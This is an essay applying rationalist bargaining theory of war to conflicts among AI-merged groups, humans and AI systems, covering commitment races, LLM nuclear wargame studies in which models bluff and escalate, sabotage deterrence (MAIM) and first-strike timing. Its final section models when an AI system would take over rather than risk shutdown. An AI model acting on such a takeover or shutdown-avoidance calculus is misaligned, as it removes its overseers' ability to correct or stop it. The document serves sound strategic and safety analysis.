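Even a war over permanent rule would destroy people, machines and energy that the winner would want to keep. Both sides could avoid that loss by agreeing beforehand on roughly the division the war would produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states so often fail to reach such an agreement. He set aside anger and stupidity and looked for reasons sensible leaders would still fight. His model can also describe merged groups, because it needs only two sides that want the same thing and can hurt each other.

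### The range of peaceful deals

Suppose North and South dispute a prize worth 1, and North would win a war with probability 0.6. War costs each side 0.1. Fighting gives North 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 on average and South 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so both would do better than fighting under any division that gives North between 0.5 and 0.7. These divisions form the bargaining range. In general, if North's chance of winning is p, and war costs North c₁ and South c₂, the range runs from p − c₁ to p + c₂.

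The range is as wide as the two sides' costs of war combined, so a more destructive war leaves more room for peace. An imbalance of power moves the range but doesn't remove it. If North's chance of winning were 0.9, it would demand at least 0.8, and South would still prefer a small share to a war that left it with nothing on average.

Two sides can't agree on peace if they disagree enough about who would win. If South wrongly puts North's chance at 0.3, it expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting and offers North at most 0.4, but North won't accept less than 0.5. If South makes a smaller error and puts North's chance at 0.45, it will offer up to 0.55, so a deal is still possible. The range of deals both would accept disappears only when the sides' combined overconfidence exceeds the combined cost of the war, which is 0.2 here.

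Fearon concluded that essentially two things can explain why rational leaders fight. They may have private information about their strength and resolve, and a motive to misrepresent it. Or they may be unable to promise credibly that they will keep a deal, for example because one side expects to be stronger later. He also considered disputes over things that can't be divided, but found this explanation less convincing.

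### Secrets and bluffs

North can't correct South's mistake just by telling the truth, because South has no reason to believe a claim that a weak North would also make. Suppose South thinks North is equally likely to be strong, with a 0.6 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.3 chance. A strong North accepts any offer of 0.5 or more, and a weak one accepts 0.2 or more. If South offers 0.5, it is sure of peace and keeps 0.5. If it offers 0.2, a weak North accepts and South keeps 0.8, but a strong North fights and South gets 0.3 on average. The low offer is worth 0.55 to South, so South makes it and accepts a 50% risk of war, though neither side has made a mistake. South would make the higher offer only if it thought North was at least 60% likely to be strong.

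Merging with AI could make bluffing harder. Engineers can copy an AI partner, test it and watch how it behaves in thousands of simulated crises, which nobody can do with a general. If strong groups could prove their strength this way, they would want to. Rivals could then infer that a group refusing inspection was weak, so a weak group would gain nothing by refusing.

Inspectors also see weaknesses. Suppose North can prove its strength only by showing South's engineers the system that runs its defences, and the engineers would learn enough to cut North's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.45. If the two sides then split the new bargaining range down the middle, North gets 0.45. Fighting with its secrets intact would give it an expected 0.5 after its losses from the war, so it refuses the inspection even though it would like peace. If the engineers learned only enough to cut its chance to 0.55,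 North would get 0.55 and agree. On these assumptions, a side will allow inspection only if it would lose less from the inspection than from the war.

Inspectors can assess a group's strength more easily than its intent, because nobody can yet reliably read the goals of an AI partner or of the person merged with it. Merging could even make a sincere person's promises weaker evidence of what her side intends. North's ambassador might honestly promise peace while copies of her AI partner planned an attack without her knowledge, so South would have to trust her promise less, even if it knew her well.

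### Prizes that nobody will divide

Suppose North and South each insist that their own AI system must train the next generation of systems, and neither will accept a mixture. North then gets everything or nothing, and neither outcome lies between 0.5 and 0.7. Fearon gave abortion and the choice of prince for the Spanish throne as examples of such all-or-nothing issues, but thought neither was entirely convincing.

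One side can often solve the problem by compensating the other with something else. South could let North's system train the successors in return for energy worth 0.4. They could also draw lots, with North having a 60% chance of winning. Both would prefer this to war, but as with Red and Blue, nobody could make the loser honour the result.

Toft argues that indivisible issues and long time horizons may explain a significant part of the violence since the end of the Cold War, and uses Russia's two wars in Chechnya as her example. She connects both to nationalism and religious belief. For example, a people that regards a place as sacred may refuse any payment for it.

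A side that expects to enjoy the prize for centuries has less reason to mind the damage from fighting. Suppose the damage to each side equals 0.1 of the value of a prize that lasts ten years. If the prize lasts a thousand years instead, and distant years count as much as near ones, the same damage is only 0.001 of its value, and the bargaining range shrinks from 0.2 to 0.002. A disagreement of half a percentage point about who would win would then be enough to prevent a deal. AI systems don't age, so a merged group might well plan further ahead than any unmerged leader would. Patience could also help keep the peace, because it makes a long and peaceful trading relationship more valuable, but only if both sides expect the relationship to last.

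A merged group's willingness to compromise would depend partly on how its developer trained the AI partner. A developer could train the system never to give up some symbol or principle, and a single update could spread that refusal to every member. The legal status of merged people could become a matter on which they refuse to compromise, since a middle option such as giving them half a vote each would probably satisfy nobody.

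### Threats made too early

A side can also try to improve its share by making a threat it can't take back. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other now has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warned that AI systems could do the same if they choose actions only by their expected consequences, regardless of who started a dispute. Such a system will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and it usually gives in to credible threats itself. It therefore has reason to commit itself before it learns what its rival has committed to. North might resolve never to accept less than 0.65, while South resolves never to give more than 0.55. Each demand lies within the bargaining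 range and would have worked alone, but together they cause a war.

The systems don't need to be greedy to end up fighting. In Kokotajlo's example, two of them resolve to punish bullies but define bullying slightly differently. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for.

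These standards can produce very similar splits. Suppose war would leave both sides with nothing, North values every unit equally, and South's satisfaction is the square root of its share. The Nash solution then gives North 0.667 of the prize, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it 0.618. If North follows the first and South the second, they could go to war over about a twentieth of the prize while both believe they are being fair.

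Intelligent systems might foresee this and wait to commit themselves until they know more. Kokotajlo replies that waiting benefits the two sides collectively but hurts a side that waits alone, so systems may commit themselves before they are wise enough to do it well. He also answers the objection that ruinous threats are rare among people today, arguing that people can't bind themselves at will, but an AI system could do so by altering its own code.

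*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), proposed that a system could resist pressure by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the method might keep a small overlap between demands from escalating to disaster.

Threats that allow for honest disagreement would also do less damage. Suppose North thinks 0.6 is fair and South offers 0.55. North could fight with a probability of just over one in three. South would then get slightly less on average than the 0.4 it would have kept by offering 0.6, so it would gain nothing by offering less. But if South sincerely believes that 0.55 is fair and won't offer more, even this milder rule leads to war about a third of the time.

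Merging with AI would make threats easier to believe. A human leader who threatens ruin may lose her nerve, but an AI partner ordered to retaliate automatically would not. If people keep the power to overrule the AI, they can still back down to avoid a fight, but rivals have less reason to believe their threats and promises. Making minds easier to inspect could also speed up the race to make commitments, because a commitment influences a rival only if the rival knows about it.

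### Humans and AI systems with little in common

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to conflict between humanity and AI systems. It considers systems that have goals that conflict with ours, can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. It leaves out much weaker systems because they would pose little risk, and much stronger ones because they would have no more reason to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants. The independent AI system in the four-actor example fits this description of a roughly human-level system.

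Goldstein thinks AI systems could fight a war even if they started without a government, though some people doubt this. He thinks they could build one gradually by striking against their employers, pooling money in cryptocurrency and eventually setting up their own police. He adds that civil wars, which don't require both sides to have a state, make up most wars today and cause most war deaths.

Goldstein expects poor information to be a serious problem. A benchmark (a standard test of AI ability) counts how many questions a system gets right, which is weak evidence of its chance of winning a war. No such war has ever happened, the main weapons might be digital, and AI systems often behave unpredictably in new situations. Two sides that are equally unsure who would win can still reach a deal, but Goldstein thinks these sides would disagree about the odds, because they would analyse the evidence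 differently and both would have reasons to bluff. Many people might also assume that AI systems will always be docile, and so put humanity's chance of victory at 100%. If each side would lose a tenth of the value at stake by fighting, whoever won, such people would offer the system at most a tenth, and a system with better than a one-in-five chance of winning would rather fight.

The second difficulty is commitment. AI systems may become much stronger after signing a deal, and some deals would themselves change who is stronger. If an AI system accepts an off switch, for example, it becomes less able to resist later demands.

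The third reason concerns how a war would escalate. Enemies often limit their wars by using focal points, obvious stopping places that both sides expect each other to notice, such as a river, a border or the difference between soldiers and civilians. In Goldstein's example, both sides get 0.4 if they fight a limited war and 0.1 if they fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if each side thinks the other is at least 50% likely to hold back. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or homeland that we could spare in return for their sparing ours, and their data centres may stand inside human cities.

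Some of Goldstein's remedies would create the missing similarities. Humanity could give AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, or publish a "price list" that matches each human city to a computing cluster. His other remedies include trade, legal rights and democratic institutions for AI systems. These measures would give AI systems something to lose, but some would also make them more powerful, which could worsen the commitment problem. He also mentions causes of war outside the bargaining model. For example, leaders might start a war with AI systems to distract voters who blame AI for their lost jobs.

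His argument applies less well to a war between North and South. Many of the old focal points would survive because members of both groups have bodies, children and cities. The line between soldiers and civilians might not survive, because an AI partner could turn an accountant into a drone operator within minutes. Each group would also understand the other's human members relatively easily, but their AI partners might differ from each other as much as either differs from a human.

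*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) concludes, more pessimistically, that a sufficiently capable AI system with a long enough time horizon will choose confrontation unless strong alignment or institutions prevent it. The analysis leaves out cases with several AI systems or human groups, so it doesn't show how North and South would affect the decision. Goldstein starts by presuming that the sides will reach a deal and asks what could prevent one, an approach that better suits a world of several powers.

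### Whether better bargainers would still fight

Two AI systems advanced enough to wage a ruinous war might avoid it by proving their strength to each other, binding themselves to an agreement and dividing disputed resources in ways human diplomats would miss. If so, wars between such systems should be rare, and any that happen need a special explanation.

Only one side may have these abilities. An AI system can't reassure people with a proof they don't understand, so the unmerged group might distrust an offer that North would accept at once. This supports Goldstein's worry about wars between humans and AI, but not about wars between equally advanced systems.

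AI systems might acquire the ability to fight before they learn to bargain well. A developer could build a rash threat into an early system, and its more capable successors might inherit it. Even highly capable systems might refuse an inspection that would prove their strength, because it would also make them easier to defeat.

Some groups might not regard war as costly. If South took satisfaction worth 0.25 in seeing North suffer, it would expect 0.55 from war instead of 0.3 and would offer North at most 0.45. North still demands 0.5, so no bargaining range exists even though both sides know the odds. People who merge could keep hatreds like this, and a loyal AI partner might help them act on them.

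### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Experiments with language models, the technology behind chatbots, provide a partial test of these arguments. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that most of the models they tested escalated conflicts between invented nations, in rare cases to nuclear war. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely inspired by the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

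On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action. The action could differ from the announcement, so the models could bluff. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. The simulation occasionally replaced an action with a more extreme one. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended, which gave that side private information.

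The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because an accident pushed GPT-5.2 further than it had chosen to go. After a nuclear-level action, which could be just a threat, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 played very differently under deadlines. It lost all its games against the other models when there was no deadline, but won 75% of those with one. In one deadline game, it repeatedly announced tougher moves than it made, and Gemini inferred that it would stay below the nuclear threshold. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear attack, which an accident escalated into all-out war. If a merged group's AI partner changed in the same way when time was short, rivals might badly mispredict its actions even after watching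 it for years.

Believing each other's threats did not reliably bring peace. Two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible, yet they crossed the nuclear threshold by turn 4 and finished their game on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Payne argues that credibility can encourage aggression as well as deter it. Each model played itself only once, but the results fit the bargaining model, in which good information helps only if there is a deal both sides would accept.

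The game's rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Fighting wore down both sides' forces but did not shrink the territory, and one side's gain was always the other's loss. In Fearon's model, peace is attractive because war destroys part of what the sides want. A player who cares only about winning territory in Payne's game therefore has almost no bargaining range, which makes the lack of concessions less surprising.

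Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models for advice instead of having them compete. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and eight models, including GPT-5.2, answered 9,514 versions of them five times each. In crises, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Recommendations to use them made up less than 2% of each model's answers.

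A game gives a model many chances to escalate, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. But even a 2% chance on every turn would add up to only about 28% over 16 turns, roughly the average length of Payne's games, whereas GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games. Models seem to be much more aggressive in a contest with a winner than when asked for advice, though the scenarios differed in other ways too.

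The advice also depended on which country the model was advising. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31% of the answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this difference may reflect the countries' actual doctrines. Even so, two groups consulting the same model might receive very different recommendations in the same crisis.

Individual models also gave inconsistent answers. When a model was asked the same crisis question five times, all five answers matched only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A group that relied on such an adviser might not know its own resolve, and so couldn't reveal that resolve to a rival even if it wanted to.

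The fixed choices may have made the models look less cooperative than they were. In a small follow-up, Jensen and colleagues let the models reject the listed options and propose their own. On arms control, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met. The bargaining model predicts this kind of deal, but the original questions did not offer it as an option.

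### Bargaining and cooperation games

Simpler games help show whether models fail because they can't find a deal or because they can't trust each other to keep it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models in four social dilemmas, which are games like the prisoner's dilemma over human review. Recent models consistently acted selfishly when they played only once, whether or not they reasoned at length first.

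The researchers then tried repeated play, reputations, a mediator that could make decisions for the players, and contracts that paid players according to the outcome. Contracts and mediators worked best. Repeated play worked much less well when the models' partners kept changing. These results suggest that capable models can cooperate when something holds them to a deal. But the experimenters enforced the deals, and no one is in a position to do that between North and South.

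Models also seem to bargain differently from people. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), a paper on how to study negotiation, describes an experiment with multiplayer bargaining games. Groups of people and groups of models achieved similar total gains, but the models made cautious proposals that others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. A refusal that might only delay a business deal could start a war in a crisis, so two kinds of negotiator with the same average gains could carry very different risks.

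### From role-play to real groups

How well these experiments predict a group's behaviour depends on who would make its decisions. If North let a model choose its military actions, tests of that model in the same role would be fairly direct evidence. If North's people kept the final say, the model would only be a stand-in for them, perhaps a poor one. In a simulated crisis between the United States and China, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Jensen and colleagues did not collect human answers to their questions, so we can't tell from their rates whether a model is more dangerous than the people it would advise.

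A model playing a president may also be writing the kind of story that fits a Cold War setting. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently with the same instructions, so the setting can't explain everything. But that difference doesn't show that any of them would behave the same way if real cities were at stake. His tournament was also small, and its deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of other details in those scenarios.

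Instructions also matter in business negotiations. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) ran 2,160 negotiations over supply contracts with nine models, keeping some information private. It cautions that the shares the models won reflect a common set of prompts, and do not measure any built-in bargaining bias separately from those prompts. A merged group's AI partner would have years of shared history with its people instead of a short prompt, and might bargain quite differently.

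The experiments also leave out many features of a real merged group. Payne's crises have only two sides, so a threatened player can't look for an ally as South could. Neither side has members who might object to a war or refuse to fight in it, or diplomats who keep talking while both sides prepare. These omissions could make the results too pessimistic or too optimistic, since allies and members can push for war as well as against it. A group planning to rely on its AI partner in a crisis would learn more from testing that partner many times, with and without a deadline, than from any of the published rates.

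## Fast gains in power and the incentive to strike first

Two groups that know each other's strength exactly may still go to war if one is about to become much stronger. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) studies such wars by assuming that neither side has secrets. Powell doubts that better information would have prevented war between Britain and Germany in 1939, because Britain grew less willing to satisfy Hitler as it learned more about his aims. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the British foreign secretary, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler.

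Two sides can go to war even when both would prefer a deal, because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, and de Garis's Terrans face it when they plan to strike before artilects exist.

### A guarantee that loses its value

Suppose the unmerged are still as strong as a rival group that is about to merge with an AI system. The two are dividing resources worth 1 in the present and 4 in the future. The winner of a war takes everything, but each side loses the equivalent of 10% of whatever is still at stake by fighting. The unmerged have a 0.5 probability of winning a war now and a 0.1 probability of winning one after the rival has merged.

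If the unmerged fight now, they expect 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 = 2.0. If they keep the peace, the rival can give them at most the whole of the present, worth 1. After merging, the rival could expect 0.9 × 4 − 0.4 = 3.2 from a war over the future, so it won't settle for less. That leaves at most 0.8 for the unmerged. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 to them, so they do better by attacking now.

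The rival also loses, because it expects 2.0 from a war now and could have had at least 3.2 in peace. A reliable promise of slightly more than a quarter of the future would be enough to prevent the attack. But both sides know that any such promise becomes worthless once the rising side dominates, as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains.

Suppose instead that merging cuts the unmerged group's chance of winning a later war only to 0.4. The group could then expect 0.4 × 4 − 0.4 = 1.2 from that war, so the rival would have to leave it at least 0.3 of the future. If the group also kept the whole of the present, it would get at least 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2, which is better than fighting now. Only the larger of the two shifts in power causes a war. With these numbers, no deal can hold if the group's later chance of winning is below 0.15, and a deal can always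 hold if that chance is above 0.35. In between, the outcome depends on how generous the group expects the stronger side to be.

Under Powell's general condition, war follows if the rising side's gain from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. In the first case, the value of war to the rising rival goes from 2.0 to 3.2, a gain of 1.2, while peace would save 1.0. In the second case, the value stays at 2.0, because the rival's better odds only make up for the part of the prize that has already gone.

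Speed matters for the same reason. Suppose the unmerged group's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in equal steps over five years, and each year's resources are worth 1. The rival can now keep the peace by giving the unmerged 0.8 of the first year's resources, then 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and finally nothing. In every year the unmerged do as well by accepting as by fighting. Neither side has a reason to start a war, even though the unmerged end with nothing.

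Goldstein expects AI systems to gain power in large steps. Their abilities grow with data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they may eventually improve themselves. A group that merged through chatbots could gain power especially fast, since its developer can update every member's AI partner overnight. If the groups could enforce agreed limits on the pace of change, these steps would be smaller.

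The theory explains how a preventive war starts better than how it ends. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that existing versions don't show how fighting solves the commitment problem unless one side is wiped out. If the unmerged won a battle but left their rival free to merge a year later, they would face the same choice again. They might therefore fight for much more than a better share of the resources. Destroying the rival's computers could be enough, but only if the rival couldn't replace them quickly.

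### Advantages that disappear with waiting

A first-strike advantage has the same effect as a coming shift in power, because a side that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to attack first. Suppose two equally strong groups each have a 0.65 chance of winning if they strike first, and each again loses 0.1 of the prize by going to war. Each expects 0.55 from attacking, and no division of the prize gives both that much. If striking first raised the chance of winning only to 0.55, each would expect 0.45 from attacking, which is less than it would get from an even split.

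Concessions can also shift power. If South gives up one data centre, North becomes a little stronger and may ask for another. Fearon found that a series of such concessions need not lead to war, as long as each changes the balance only slightly. Powell adds that the danger comes from a single concession that changes it greatly, such as giving up control of a mountain pass. In his version of the model, if war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, a single concession must raise the other side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points to cause a war. Handing over the keys that authorise updates to every member's AI partner might well shift the balance that much.

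Leaders may also fight to stay in office. Suppose South has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the disputed resources. Whoever governs South keeps 80% of its share and leaves the rest to the opposition. South's present leaders have a 40% chance of staying in power if there is peace and a 90% chance if they win a war. They expect to get 0.22 of the resources from an even split and about 0.30 from war, although South as a whole would get 0.5 from the split and only 0.4 from war. North would concede at most 0.6 to avoid fighting, which would give South's leaders 0.26, still less than they expect from war. Leaders who feared that their AI partners were about to make them unnecessary could have a similar incentive to fight.

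Guarding against attack indefinitely can take so many resources that war seems preferable. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into dictatorship. Suppose two equal groups each own half of the total resources and must each spend 0.15 of the total on defence in every period, leaving each with 0.35. If each side would lose 0.1 in a war and the winner could stop arming, an even chance of winning everything would be worth 0.4 to each side, so both would rather fight than stay on guard. AI could make war more or less attractive, since it might make watching a rival cheaper but might also increase the number of threats to watch for.

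### A race between attack and defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether the first powerful AI system could disable its rivals before they were ready. Their model uses three lengths of time. Attack time is how long the leading system needs to plan and carry out an attack. Defence time is how long the second system needs to protect itself. Lag time is how long after the first system the second one started. A single system prevails if attack time is less than lag time plus defence time.

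Suppose the leader needs ten days to attack, and its rival starts six days later and needs five days to build a defence. The attack comes a day before the defence is ready. The rival loses because it started late, even though it needs only half as much time as the leader.

Nobody knows how long the lag, an attack or a defence would last, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assign probabilities to the possible orderings of these times by length. In their example, they assume that the lag lasts months, that attacks and defences take days, and that a defence probably takes about half as long as an attack.

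| Order, from longest to shortest | Probability | Does one system prevail? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |

The first four rows add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound, because in the last two rows the attack takes longer than either the lag or the defence but might still take less time than both together.

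Most of this number comes from the long lag. Another of their calculations uses an average lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, in any unit of time, and gives a probability of about 0.3%. Zuckerberg's claim that companies absorb each other's innovations within months doesn't show which case is more realistic, since even a one-month lag is long if an attack takes a few days.

The simple model also makes eight assumptions:

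- There are only two systems.
- The leader can only attack and the other can only defend.
- Both act as soon as they are able to.
- Both know which of them is ahead.
- An attack always succeeds against a system without a finished defence and always fails against one with a defence.
- They interact only once.
- Neither knows what the other has chosen.
- They cannot avoid the conflict by bargaining.

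Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax the first four assumptions, which generally makes an attack less attractive. A system that might not be the leader has to allow for another attacking first. With more rivals, it has to divide its resources among more targets, and if those rivals have different weaknesses, it needs a different plan for each. Limiting every system's access to computing power could also help. If attack time is 100, defence time 50 and lag time 51, the attacker wins by one unit. If attack and defence both take 50% longer and the lag time stays the same, the times become 150 and 75, and the defender is ready 24 units before the attacker.

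The leader also has to prefer attacking to peace. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It attacks only if its chance of success is above 60%. If it values a failed attack at 50 instead, it attacks at any chance above 20%. At a 92% chance of success, it holds back only if it values a failed attack at −400 or less.

For war, the most important assumption is the last one, that the systems cannot bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that the weaker system has no reason to make concessions, because they would strengthen the leader, which would still gain by attacking afterwards. This is another commitment problem. They accept that a leader with much to gain from trade might keep its word, which would make it more likely that several systems survive. The 0.92 therefore applies to the case where nobody can make a deal, and isn't a forecast that one group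 will conquer the others.

They also doubt that the model fits a conflict between AI systems and humans. It assumes that a successful attack permanently destroys the victim, as might happen to a program, whereas defeating humanity would be more like a conventional war. Merged groups fall between the two. If South disabled North's AI partners, North's people would still have their bodies, their weapons and perhaps their backups. How well they could fight on would depend on how much of their own judgement they had kept.

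### Why merged groups may fear a first strike

A security dilemma arises when one group's steps to protect itself make another group less safe. North might build a system that finds software flaws so that it can repair its own software. South can't easily tell this system from one built to break into South's computers, and North could use it for both. If South builds one in response, North has more reason to worry than before, though neither group wanted to attack.

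Cyber operations seem to favour the attacker when both sides spend little. Suppose South's software has 100 flaws, and South and North each find one at random. There is only a 1% chance that the flaw North found is the one South repaired. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that larger investments may favour the defender, who can eventually find nearly all the flaws. But repairing most of them may not be enough. If South has repaired 90 of the 100, it is safe 90% of the time from a rival that finds one flaw, but only 58% of the time from one that finds five.

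Merging could make a successful cyberattack much more damaging. An attack that shuts down ordinary office software loses people a day's work, but an attack on AI partners could leave millions of people, including those who would order a response, unable to make their usual decisions. Each group would therefore gain more by striking first. The unmerged group is weaker in most ways, but its members can still think without the network.

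If North and South depended on the same AI supplier, an attacker such as the independent AI system could disable both by breaking into one company instead of two. Sharing a supplier would also remove some of the protection that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect from rivals having different weaknesses. Both groups could keep a second supplier, but a backup would weaken the restraint that shared dependence provides.

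Updates that reach every member at once help both attackers and defenders. A false update could disable a whole group within an hour, and a genuine one could repair a dangerous flaw just as quickly. If North sent each update to a tenth of its members and waited a week before sending it to the rest, a false one would probably harm only that tenth. But the other nine-tenths would wait a week for every urgent repair. North could partly avoid this trade-off by testing updates on AI partners that no person relies on, as long as an attacker couldn't design an update that caused harm only after the test.

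### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose turning the fear of a rival's sudden gain into a deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States would threaten to sabotage any project aimed at dominating the world through superintelligence. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in retaliation.

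The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains why a state would make this threat. A rival that builds superintelligence can threaten other states' security if it keeps control of the system, and endangers every state, including itself, if it loses control. Other states therefore have a reason to intervene in either case, perhaps with a cyberattack on the project. In Powell's terms, sabotage is a way to stop a large shift in power without fighting a full war.

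Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise the red line of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that such projects are easy to disrupt, because their data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, the companies that run them have lax security, and their chips come through fragile supply chains.

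Critics doubt that states would know when to act. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the red lines are unclear and hard to monitor, and questions whether sabotage could stop progress. Abecassis also thinks a recursion could take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that states would struggle to follow each other's progress as closely as MAIM requires. A state that can't tell whether a rival has crossed a red line might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

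Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion lasting months to years, and that a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the US power grid to test where the line is. But rivals may have left the grid alone for other reasons, which weakens the example. A blackout is also much easier to detect than a laboratory's researchers no longer making the decisions.

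Another objection, made by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is that MAIM lacks the clear red line and reliable threat of devastating retaliation that nuclear deterrence has. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage is meant to stop a project, not to punish one, so it doesn't depend on retaliation or even on anyone knowing who was responsible. They compare it to American efforts to halt Iran's nuclear programme. This answers the point about retaliation, but an anonymous attack could lead the victim to blame the wrong group.

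Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues question whether the threat would deter anyone. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that halts its AI programme suffers essentially the same loss as one whose programme a rival destroys. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to North, and sabotage would succeed nine times in ten and leave North with nothing. Continuing is then worth 10 on average, so North does better to continue if stopping would also leave it with nothing. But if it can stop just short of the red line and keep ordinary AI systems worth 30, it does better to stop, and the threat works. The objection is strongest against a red line so strict or so vague that a state would have to give up nearly all its AI work to be safe.

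Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat could help even against a state determined to continue, because that state would have to spend resources on protection and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They want states to begin with mild sabotage and escalate in announced steps while developing ways to inspect each other's data centres. They reject Rehman's description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive" because they regard the sabotage as self-defence against an aggressive attempt to dominate everyone.

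Hendrycks and Khoja point out that poor visibility and sudden progress would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. But an open threat of sabotage gives laboratories another reason to hide and fortify their work. They warn that a state which loses hope of disrupting its rivals might prefer preventive war. Under MAIM, states should therefore avoid protecting their projects so heavily that others see it as an escalation. A rival that saw such protection being built would have to decide whether to strike before it was finished.

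A merged group would find this much harder to accept than a state would today. If North used the same data centres to train new systems and to run its members' AI partners, leaving those centres open to sabotage would also expose its members' minds. South couldn't use minor sabotage as a warning either, because even a brief shutdown would harm millions of people. North could reduce this danger by training new systems in separate buildings and telling its rivals which ones they were, but it would then have to prove that no training was happening elsewhere. If it did so, even the unmerged group might be able to threaten a training project, since sabotage can take far fewer resources than war.

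### An AI system that people can shut down

People may also want to shut down an AI system before it becomes too powerful. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) calculates when the system would rather take control than risk being shut down. In the model, the system earns 1 unit in every period it runs, and in each period there is a fixed chance that people shut it down permanently. If the system takes over instead, it loses one period's earnings and some further amount, but the takeover always succeeds and permanently removes the risk of shutdown.

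Whether an AI system tries to take over depends partly on its patience. Suppose it values a unit in the next period at 0.99 of a unit now and has a 1% chance of being shut down in each period. Staying under human control is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.25 units. Taking over is worth 99 units minus any further cost, so the system takes over if that cost is below about 48.75 units. A less patient system, which values a unit in the next period at 0.9 and faces a 10% risk of shutdown, takes over only if the cost is below about 3.74 units. A system that values a unit in the next period at 0.5 never takes over, even if it faces a 50% risk.

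The middle row of the table gives the example of the patient system, and the same formula gives the other two.

| Chance of shutdown in each period | Value of staying under control | Takeover pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 8.0 |
| 1% | 50.25 | 48.75 |
| 5% | 16.8 | 82.2 |

If taking over carries a penalty of 60 for the system, it stays under human control when the risk of being shut down is 1%. But if frightened people become five times as likely to shut it down, it does better by taking over, which justifies their fear. This is a security dilemma. The paper argues that no stable peace exists if the system would lose nothing by fighting, because people then do best to shut it down first. If it would lose by fighting, and people know this, both sides can safely trust each other. People could also reduce the danger by credibly promising to use the off switch less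 often.

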